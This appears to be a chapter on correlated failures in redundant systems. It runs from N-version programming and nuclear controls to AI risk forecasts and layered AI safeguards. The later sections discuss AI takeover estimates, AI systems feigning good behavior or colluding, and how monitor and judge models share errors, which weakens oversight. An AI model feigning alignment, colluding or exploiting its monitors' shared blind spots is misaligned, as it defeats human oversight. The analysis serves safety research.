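Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to evaluate 241 yes-or-no conditions to decide whether to launch a missile. After the students had tested their own work, each program had to handle 200 typical inputs correctly to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the accepted programs on one million random inputs, generated to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use.

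Six of the 27 programs never failed. The average failure rate was 7 in 10,000, and the worst program failed on about 9 inputs in 1,000. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If all 27 had failed independently at the average rate, this would have happened on about 170 inputs. The expected number is even lower because their rates differed. The gap is more than 80 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Knight and Leveson's own test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level.

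Redundancy still helped. Knight and Leveson's later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, compares their results with those of other university experiments. Three of these experiments have figures for both single programs and voting groups of three. The last column below shows what independence would predict if every program had the average failure rate.

| Experiment | Failures of one program, per million inputs | Failures of three programs that vote | Prediction under independence |
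|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 programs | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| NASA, 20 programs | 6,000 | 200 | 110 |
| Kelly, 18 programs | 270,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting cut failures about 17-fold, but it would have cut them nearly 500-fold if the programs had failed independently. The gap was much smaller in the other experiments because their programs failed more often, and neglected dependence matters most when failures are rare. Kelly's figures are weaker evidence because he used only 100 inputs and may have chosen difficult ones.

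These averages do not show how well a particular set of three programs will perform. Littlewood points out that when an input exposed a common fault, anywhere from none to all three of the programs in a chosen set might have it. A buyer gets one such set and usually cannot tell how many of its programs have such a fault.

Knight and Leveson found that many of the faults that made programs fail together seemed unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the code. They concluded that these faults affected the same inputs because of what the programs were computing for those inputs. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures correlated with those in the program of a student who had none.

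### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why programs' failures can be dependent even if the programmers have no contact. They consider all the programmers who could write a program to a given specification, and define θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x. In this model, a finished program either always fails on a given input or never does, so the probability of failure comes from not knowing which programmer will get the job.

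If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs that occur in use gives the variance formula again. Eckhardt and Lee therefore prove that programs fail independently, on average, only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Littlewood's example is an airplane's flight-control program, for which landing in severe wind shear is probably harder than level flight in calm air.

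The variation does not have to be extreme. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no programmer's version to fail, and no input defeats more than one programmer in ten. The average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. The formula gives about 6 joint failures of two programs per million inputs, nearly 150 times as many as if the programs failed independently. To get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, a designer would need 17 programs instead of the 5 that would be enough if failures were independent.

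Adding programs can make the vote less reliable. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, the majority in a large enough group will almost certainly be wrong on that input. Adding programs then improves the results on easier inputs but worsens them on the hardest. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the vote is most reliable with seven programs. They invented the failure distributions in their examples because they had almost no evidence about real ones, so the examples show that this can happen but not whether it is typical.

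The model also describes an average over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs might never fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a fair coin that lands heads twice in a row, which does not prove that the coin is biased. Similarly, one such pair does not prove that the method produces independent programs.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws its methods from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens if a designer makes the teams work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method now has its own θ, and the chance that one program of each kind fails is:

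P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Since a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different programs can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all inputs are type 1 and half are type 2. Programs written by method A fail on 3 in 1,000 type 1 inputs and 1 in 1,000 type 2 inputs, while programs written by method B do the reverse. Every program therefore fails on 2 in 1,000 inputs overall. If failures are independent within each type, two A programs fail together on 5 inputs per million, the average of 9 per million for type 1 and 1 per million for type 2. An A program and a B program fail together on only 3 per million. If failures were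 independent across all inputs, either pair would fail together on 4 per million.

Littlewood thinks a positive covariance is more likely in practice, since some problems are hard whatever the method. Even then, if A and B are equally good and their hard inputs do not coincide completely, a mixed pair fails together less often than two programs of the same kind. But if B is much worse than A, two A programs may be better. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for the best mix when the system needs two working programs out of three.

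Littlewood extends the result to hardware. Two manufacturers might make parts to the same design but test them differently, so that each maker's surviving parts resist a different kind of stress. To justify using diverse parts, the designer needs only some evidence that the two makers' parts are vulnerable to different conditions, and does not have to assume that the parts fail independently.

### The critics and the reply

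Most criticism of the 1986 experiment came from Avizienis and his former students, who argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They said that the programming was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the task, which had a six-page specification, was too small for real diversity. They also pointed to a later UCLA study in which six teams wrote programs in six languages and identical faults were rare.

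Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than the programs in any earlier UCLA experiment with published rates. The 200 inputs were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own tests. Their programs averaged 554 lines, compared with 1,288 for UCLA's Pascal version, and they regarded both tasks as small by industrial standards. They had kept the specification short so that programmers could choose their own algorithms, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms.

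Their strongest reply is that the UCLA study never tested independence. It counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a test of independence has to count joint failures. The NASA experiment counted them, using a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the results and also rejects independence.

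UCLA's own counts are a further reason for caution. Before acceptance, the team removed 82 faults, including one identical pair shared by two programs. Later tests and inspection found 11 more, again including one identical pair. Shared faults were therefore about 2 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second. Two pairs are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier point that β rises when engineers remove independent failures faster than shared ones. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

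The critics were right that one experiment with students cannot settle how professional teams would perform. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this in 1986 by limiting their conclusion to that particular application. A better process might reduce the variation in θ, but at the time nobody had done the controlled comparison of joint failures needed to show this. Still, a designer who assumes independence is relying on a claim that failed both times these researchers tested it.

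Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the low failure rates airliners need. The programs would have to run long enough to reveal joint failures that should hardly ever happen, and if engineers could test for that long, they could measure the whole system's reliability directly.

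N-version programming was expensive, so most later work on it stayed within safety-critical industries. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so cheap that people are again experimenting with many programs written from one specification. With hundreds of programs, researchers could estimate θ for individual inputs, which Eckhardt and Lee could not do. But the results would apply to programs written by those models, and such programs may share errors that human teams would not make.

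### Digital controls in nuclear plants

When nuclear plants replace analog safety controls with digital ones, a fault in shared software can disable every channel that runs it, as happened with Ariane's two computers.

One response is to claim only modest reliability for the software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. A later study showed that the plant's risk would still be tolerable at one in 1,000, and the regulator accepted that figure. Engineers can check such a claim with a few thousand realistic tests, whereas no test could check GE's 1960s figure for its shutdown system.

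In its 2018 guidance, the US NRC told plants to keep assessing shared software faults and to show, for reactor shutdown and emergency systems, that they had dealt with any such weaknesses. Under a 2021 industry proposal, the analyst assumes that a shared fault has disabled the whole digital system and calculates how much the risk of core damage rises, which avoids estimating the probability of a software failure. The size of the increase determines how much protection against software faults the plant needs.

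This approach does not rely on independence and works well for deciding whether a system needs a separate backup. It is less useful for comparing two designs, because it assumes that both have failed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticizes it for hiding the safety that a digital upgrade may add, but acknowledges that nuclear engineers have no agreed method for estimating software reliability.

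A method developed at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maps a control system layer by layer to find software faults that could disable redundant parts, then estimates their probabilities and traces their effects on the plant. Where failure data are scarce, it borrows techniques for estimating human error. In an analysis using this method, shared software faults were quite unlikely, and the estimated core-damage risk was lower with the digital system than with the analog one. These results are encouraging, but the low probability comes from a model, and too few joint software failures are on record to check it closely.

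More recently, Ma and colleagues have separated two problems that people often discuss together as digital common-cause failure. In the first, redundant channels fail because their software has the same fault. In the second, a single digital controller fails and disables several pumps or valves that depend on it, perhaps in different safety systems. They recommend including the controller explicitly in the fault tree, as analysts do with a shared power supply.

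Analysts still need an estimate for undiscovered faults in redundant channels. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked INL to explore whether operating records could supply common-cause parameters for digital equipment, and the study was still unfinished in July 2026. Even with good records, a parameter estimated for one software version may be of little use for the next, because an update can remove old faults and introduce new ones in every channel at once.

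## AI risk estimates that multiply several steps

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no records of joint failures, not even the few that nuclear analysts have. Some break the catastrophe, or the technology that could cause it, into steps that must all happen, give each step a probability, and multiply. The result can be far too low, as GE's figure for its shutdown system was, but only if they multiply the wrong probabilities.

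### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. The report concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

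| Premise, assuming that those above it are true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
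| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to give these numbers much weight. His low and high estimates for each premise gave overall probabilities of about 0.1 per cent and about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to above 10 per cent.

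The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021. Developers sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, though people disagree about how close these come to the full definition. In a later exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, one critic proposed spending of $1 billion a year as a test of strong incentives and thought companies had already passed any reasonable test. Another participant agreed that buyers would pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system, but still gave the premise about incentives a probability of only 90 to 95 per cent, because some other kind of AI might be more useful by the time anyone can build such systems.

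If both premises turn out true, the other four multiply to about 10 per cent:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The estimate would almost double even if views about how dangerous the systems are stayed the same. But the four remaining probabilities might need to change too, because they cover every date before 2070 when the first premise could come true. One reason Carlsmith gave for hope on the third premise was that 50 years is a long time to make progress. That reason mostly no longer applies if APS systems arrive in the 2020s.

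### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, asked how soon the technology would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to require systems already at work on a large scale, and multiplied ten steps:

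| Step, assuming that those above it happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
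| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The paper acknowledges that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 58 per cent each would give the paper's overall estimate. To reach 10 per cent, the steps would have to average about 79 per cent.

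Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore checked whether they had mistakenly used unconditional probabilities. They say they expected chip factories and power stations to be built much faster in a world already close to transformative AGI, so they raised the probability of that step. They also made war and regulation more likely in such a world, since the technology would threaten people's jobs and rival countries' security. Because success at the technical steps makes these derailments more likely, multiplying unconditional probabilities there would have given too high a total.

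The steps for running cost and chip production both depend on how much computation an AGI needs, which is unknown. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were 80 per cent confident that it lay between one ten-thousandth of the human brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. If running costs fall below $25 an hour, the amount needed is probably near the low end of that range, so the world would also need fewer chips. The 46 per cent for chip production is therefore right only if it assumes that running costs have already fallen that far. The conclusion holds either way, because the total would be only about 0.9 per cent even if chip production were certain in those cases.

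### When multiplying is correct

The general multiplication rule extends to any number of steps:

P(all happen) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Multiplying the probability of each step, conditional on the earlier steps, gives the exact probability that all of them happen, however strongly they depend on each other. Carlsmith's report and the essay on AGI by 2043 both use this method, so pointing out that the steps are correlated is not enough to refute them. A critic has to show that some of the numbers are not the conditional probabilities the formula requires.

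One mistake is to use a step's marginal probability instead of its probability given the earlier steps. The crude version of this is unlikely with some of Carlsmith's premises. For example, AI systems cannot take power from humanity without seeking it, so anyone who estimates his fifth premise has to assume the fourth. A subtler version, which is easier to make, is to imagine that the earlier steps have happened but revise the rest of one's picture of the world too little. Another mistake is to average each step over several people or scenarios and multiply the averages.

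Suppose an argument has six steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening. If they are independent, all six happen 1 time in 64, or 1.6 per cent. Now suppose that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, every step has an 80 per cent chance, and in the other every step has a 20 per cent chance. Within each kind of world the steps are independent. Each step still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all six happen is:

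(0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.13

That is about 13 per cent, eight times the first answer. An author who used the correct conditional probabilities would also get 13 per cent:

| Step | Marginal probability | Probability if all earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 68% |
| Third | 50% | 76% |
| Fourth | 50% | 79% |
| Fifth | 50% | 80% |
| Sixth | 50% | 80% |
| Product | 1.6% | 13% |

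Each step that happens is evidence for the favorable kind of world, and after two steps the odds of being in it are already 16 to 1. An author who assigned 50 per cent to each of six steps and multiplied them would get the wrong total, even though each marginal probability was right.

The same dependence weakens an argument in which any one of six routes is enough. If the six are independent, the chance that at least one works is 98 per cent. With the two kinds of world, it falls to 87 per cent, because all six often fail together in the unfavorable kind. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk when the routes are six ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and overstates the safety when they are six safeguards, any of which would prevent one.

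If the author can name the shared factor, they can model it as a separate event, as engineers do with a shared power supply. Here the author would first ask which kind of world this is, then multiply the probabilities of the six steps separately for each kind.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people nearly always misuse this method, and he describes three mistakes that he calls the multiple-stage fallacy (quoted in Kaufman 2016, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*). First, people multiply unconditional probabilities, and even those who condition each stage on the earlier ones update too little on successes they have only imagined. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely.

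Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Trump won the nomination, and Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver had published a long postmortem.

Yudkowsky concedes that one upset does not prove that 2 per cent was too low in August 2015, but he objects to what the forecast implied later. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most 25 per cent, since two stages remained. In the example with two kinds of world, the chance of passing the last two stages after passing four is 64 per cent. The numbers in that example are invented, but they show how much four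 successes can reveal about a common factor, such as a candidate's skill at campaigning.

Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method. His other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that a footnote in his original post described every probability as conditional on the earlier steps going well. He also said that he saw no other route to revival with more than a 0.1 per cent chance, and that he was not a motivated skeptic because he had wanted cryonics to work. He accepted that it is hard to revise probabilities enough in response to imagined events, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

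Kaufman defends decomposition because it makes people think through each step, which guards against overoptimistic plans. His example is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict sales. A company might estimate how many people who see an advertisement will visit its website, how many visitors will start an order, and how many of those will pay. He thinks these predictions are much better than guesses at the final number.

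The funnel is good evidence that the arithmetic works. Its probabilities are conditional from the start because a company can measure each rate among the people who completed the previous step. But an author estimating AI risk has to imagine worlds that have built APS systems, since nobody can measure how often humanity loses power in them, and the funnel is not evidence that people do this well.

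Some forecasters of world politics also break questions into steps, because they think people overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a clash between two countries leading to war. If they are right, decomposition corrects one bias but introduces another, and the better method depends on which bias is larger. Two disputed examples are not enough to settle this, and Kaufman asked his readers for more.

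### Soares's criticism and Carlsmith's replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, applied the objection to the 5 per cent estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain put each step near 50 per cent, so an argument with n steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. He noticed that 5 per cent lies between the two and suspected that the estimate came largely from the multi-step format.

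Carlsmith anticipated part of this by including an appendix with a three-premise version of his argument. Its probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent also multiply to about 5 per cent. This check is weak because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions.

Soares also tested himself. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. For the six premises he chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. He took the drop as a sign that he too had adjusted the later steps too little. The drop also suggests that the number of steps explains only a small part of the dispute, since doubling the steps lowered his total by 8 percentage points and his six-step total is still 64 points above Carlsmith's.

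Much of that gap comes from the third and fifth premises, on which Soares gave substantive reasons. He expected developers under pressure to deploy badly flawed systems. He also thought that few AI systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not to defeat humanity. The fourth premise would then nearly guarantee the fifth. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect this link. Raising its probability from 40 to 80 per cent would double his total.

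On the method itself, Carlsmith answered that some arguments require more separate things to be true than others. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, multiplying the probabilities is the right response. The skill lies in splitting an argument into steps that match its separate uncertainties. If a common factor links several premises, the author should make that factor a premise. Silver's forecast would have needed the premise that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, along with some chance that he would win even if he wasn't.

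Carlsmith suggested three candidates for such a factor in his own argument: AI capabilities might advance very fast, institutions might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about AI. Carlsmith saw no physical reason for the difficulty of controlling AI systems to depend on when people can build them. But if either turned out as Yudkowsky expects, that would be evidence that his other predictions are sound. The valves that share one uncertain failure rate are linked in the same way.

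Soares also objected to the way the report presents survival. In Carlsmith's argument a catastrophe requires six things, so humanity survives if any one of them does not happen. With even odds at every step, this format gives a 63 in 64 chance of survival. Soares thought that survival itself required several things to go right, such as 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. As an illustration, he gave these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

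Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether humanity really needs all three. Suppose it survives for certain if it has all three, and has a 1 in 5 chance otherwise. The chance of survival is then:

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 0.38

A small chance that the outcome can occur without all three conditions therefore adds more than 15 percentage points. A long list of requirements can mislead in either direction, depending on which outcome the author says requires them.

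### What the reviewers' numbers show

Several people reviewed the 2021 report and gave their own estimates for its six premises. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, uses these estimates to look for dependence between the premises. It reports the correlation across reviewers for each of the 15 pairs of premises, and 13 of these correlations are positive. For example, reviewers who thought safe systems were hard to build also tended to think that power-seeking would end in takeover.

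If the signs of the 15 correlations were independent coin tosses, at least 13 would be positive only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The post says this test deserves almost no trust, partly because the correlations all come from the same six sets of answers and so are not independent. A few generally gloomy reviewers can make most of them positive at once. The post also raises the possibility that the test would have been left out if the result had gone the other way.

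Even a sound test would have measured correlation between reviewers' answers, not dependence between events, so it could not have shown that any one reviewer's product is wrong. Suppose ten engineers each estimate how often pump A and pump B fail. The pessimists will give high figures for both and the optimists low ones, so the estimates will be correlated even if the pumps fail independently. All ten might also give identical figures for two pumps that always fail together.

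It does matter to anyone who combines the reviewers' answers. Ten reviewers, including Soares, gave figures for all six premises. The table compares their averages with the original estimates.

| Premise | Original estimate | Average of ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 64% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 71% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 56% |
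| Damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% | 61% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 57% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% |
| Product | 5% | 8% |

Multiplying the averages gives about 8 per cent. Multiplying each reviewer's six figures first, and then averaging the ten results, gives about 17 per cent. The second method is correct for someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right. In that case, each premise that comes true makes the reviewers who gave it a higher probability more likely to be right, just as each step in the earlier example favored one kind of world. Multiplying the averages leaves out this shift.

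The reviewers disagreed widely, however. Their individual products range from 0.00002 per cent to 69 per cent, with a median of about 6 per cent, and two reviewers account for about two-thirds of the 17 per cent average.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* also suggests why people update too little. A forecaster's estimates for different steps often rest on one general belief, such as that powerful incentives usually overwhelm caution. If the early steps turn out differently than expected, that belief is in doubt, but it is hard to imagine the future without it. The post compares this to a trader who loses money on three different companies' shares on three successive days. The trader should hesitate to bet against the market on the fourth, even without knowing what was wrong with the first three bets.

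The post supports this with a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners. If a simple process produces a series of statements, the probability such a reasoner gives to the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 1 as the series grows. The theorem describes the long run, so it does not determine how confident anyone should be about the sixth step of an argument.

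### Routes that bypass a step

Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the chance that every listed step happens, but the outcome might also happen without one of them. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith therefore calls his 5 per cent a lower bound, and he would have added one or two percentage points for such cases.

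If a fraction f of the total risk comes from routes that bypass a premise, then:

total risk = product of the steps / (1 − f)

Adding one or two points to 5 per cent implies that f is between about 17 and 29 per cent. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that f was close to a half, a value that would have doubled the estimate to 10 per cent. He argued that almost any scenario in which AI takes power includes the first premise and the last three. *Multiple stages of fallacy* likewise treats bypass routes as a smaller problem than poor conditioning. But one reviewer, whose six figures multiply to 44 per cent, put the overall risk at 65 per cent.

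Bypass routes matter much more if someone uses the 0.4 per cent estimate for AGI by 2043 as an upper limit on AI risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish two dangers. In the first, AI systems cause harm by doing ordinary work on a huge scale, which requires them to be cheap and numerous. In the second, a superintelligent system carries out a single attack, such as designing a virus that kills everyone. Their estimate covers only the first danger, and they point out that cost is irrelevant to the second.

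A single attack might not need low running costs, mass-produced robots or a massive expansion of chip production. The other seven steps in their table multiply to about 9 per cent, more than twenty times their figure for all ten. This is a rough figure, because they estimated the later steps on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened. It is also not a probability of catastrophe, since a system able to carry out such an attack might never do so.

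## Safety arguments that count layers of protection for AI

Carlsmith's premises are steps that must all happen before a catastrophe. A related argument applies to layers of safeguards. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and use a second model to monitor it. Each layer should be enough by itself to prevent harm, so harm occurs only if they all fail at once. Engineers call this arrangement defense in depth. It is the closest AI counterpart to a plant with redundant pumps, because in both cases an AND gate joins the failures.

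The product rule is easy to misuse in these arguments, because testing one safeguard alone gives only its marginal probability of missing an attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation for independent layers, which multiplies their miss rates.

### Ten layers and one shared weakness

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a stack of ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, they all fail in 1 case out of 10 billion. If they always fail together, the stack fails in 1 case out of 10, ten times as often as the single technique.

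Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that a tenth of each technique's failures come from a weakness that all ten share, which is a β of 0.1:

P(all ten fail) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

The ten layers now give the same protection as the single better technique, and an eleventh layer with the same weakness would add no protection. The product rule understates the risk by a factor of 100 million.

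### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

Alignment techniques are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. Dung and Mai examined seven of them and asked whether each could fail under any of seven conditions:

- developers cannot or will not accept the cost of safety, including weaker performance
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- systems learn early in development to feign good behavior
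- several AI systems collude
- training on a narrow harmful task spreads bad behavior to other areas
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- systems generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways

The table counts the conditions that they marked as a threat to each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Threatening conditions, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Human ratings steer the training | 5 |
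| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | 6 |
| Debate | Two systems argue and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behavior | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
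| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker systems, and training builds the combined skill into a stronger one | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. These three techniques are the easiest to combine because they fit the way companies already train models, but combining them probably adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Dangerous generalization is the only condition that threatens both, and it threatens every technique except Scientist AI. However, Dung and Mai knew of no highly general system trained through debate.

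Dung and Mai reached these results through reading and argument, not experiments, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table also disagree about iterated amplification. They write that the systems working on separate subtasks might deceive people or collude, but their table lists neither problem for the technique. Counting both would raise its total from two to four.

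A shared condition is also only a possible coupling factor. Dung and Mai do not estimate how likely each condition is, or how often two techniques would both fail if it arose, so their table, like the FAA's common-mode analysis, can't be used to calculate a β. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may have less in common with training methods than the training methods have with each other.

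The advice to favor techniques with unusual weaknesses follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose an existing safeguard fails in 10 per cent of cases. If a new one fails in only 5 per cent of cases overall, but in 40 per cent of those where the existing one fails, both will fail in 4 per cent of cases. If the new one instead fails in 20 per cent of cases, independently of the existing one, both will fail in 2 per cent.

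### Shared errors between language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, and researchers can directly measure whether the two make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

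On the larger leaderboard, two models' wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 13 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the smaller one, they matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 33 per cent. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for developers, who would normally want an accurate model as the checker.

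These percentages are not beta factors. Suppose that a checker answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. The chance that an error gets past it is:

P(error passes) = P(first model errs) × P(checker errs, given that the first has) × P(same wrong answer, given that both err)

Kim and colleagues mainly measure the last factor, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The 33 per cent expected from random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But an error passes the checker whatever the reason for the match. At a match rate of 60 per cent instead of 33, about 1.8 times as many errors would pass, even if the checker were no more likely than usual to err on the questions the first model gets wrong.

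When tested as judges, each model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted the wrong answers that it would have given too.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where zero means two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects real quality, since accurate models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

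In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of this. They acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that similarity causes the favoritism. The models in both studies are well out of date, so neither study can show whether the trend has continued.

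Safeguards that look different can also work in similar ways. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two functioned similarly. Even if a safety argument counts them as two layers, they may provide little more protection than one.

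### Nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested somewhat newer models and counted how often a whole panel failed. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items, and each model got 28 to 36 per cent of them wrong.

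Multiplying the nine error rates gives a chance of about 1 in 25,000 that all nine are wrong on the same item. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, about 1,300 times as often as that. Some of those 51 may be sentences that people also interpret differently, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Kohli also expressed the dependence as a number of independent votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the formula is:

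effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) convert this result into a beta factor. Assuming each reviewer misses a tenth of faults, they get a β of about 0.46, compared with the 0.005 to 0.05 they take from IEC 61508 for diverse electronics. They describe the conversion as "indicative, not established", partly because Kohli's judges were not doing audits.

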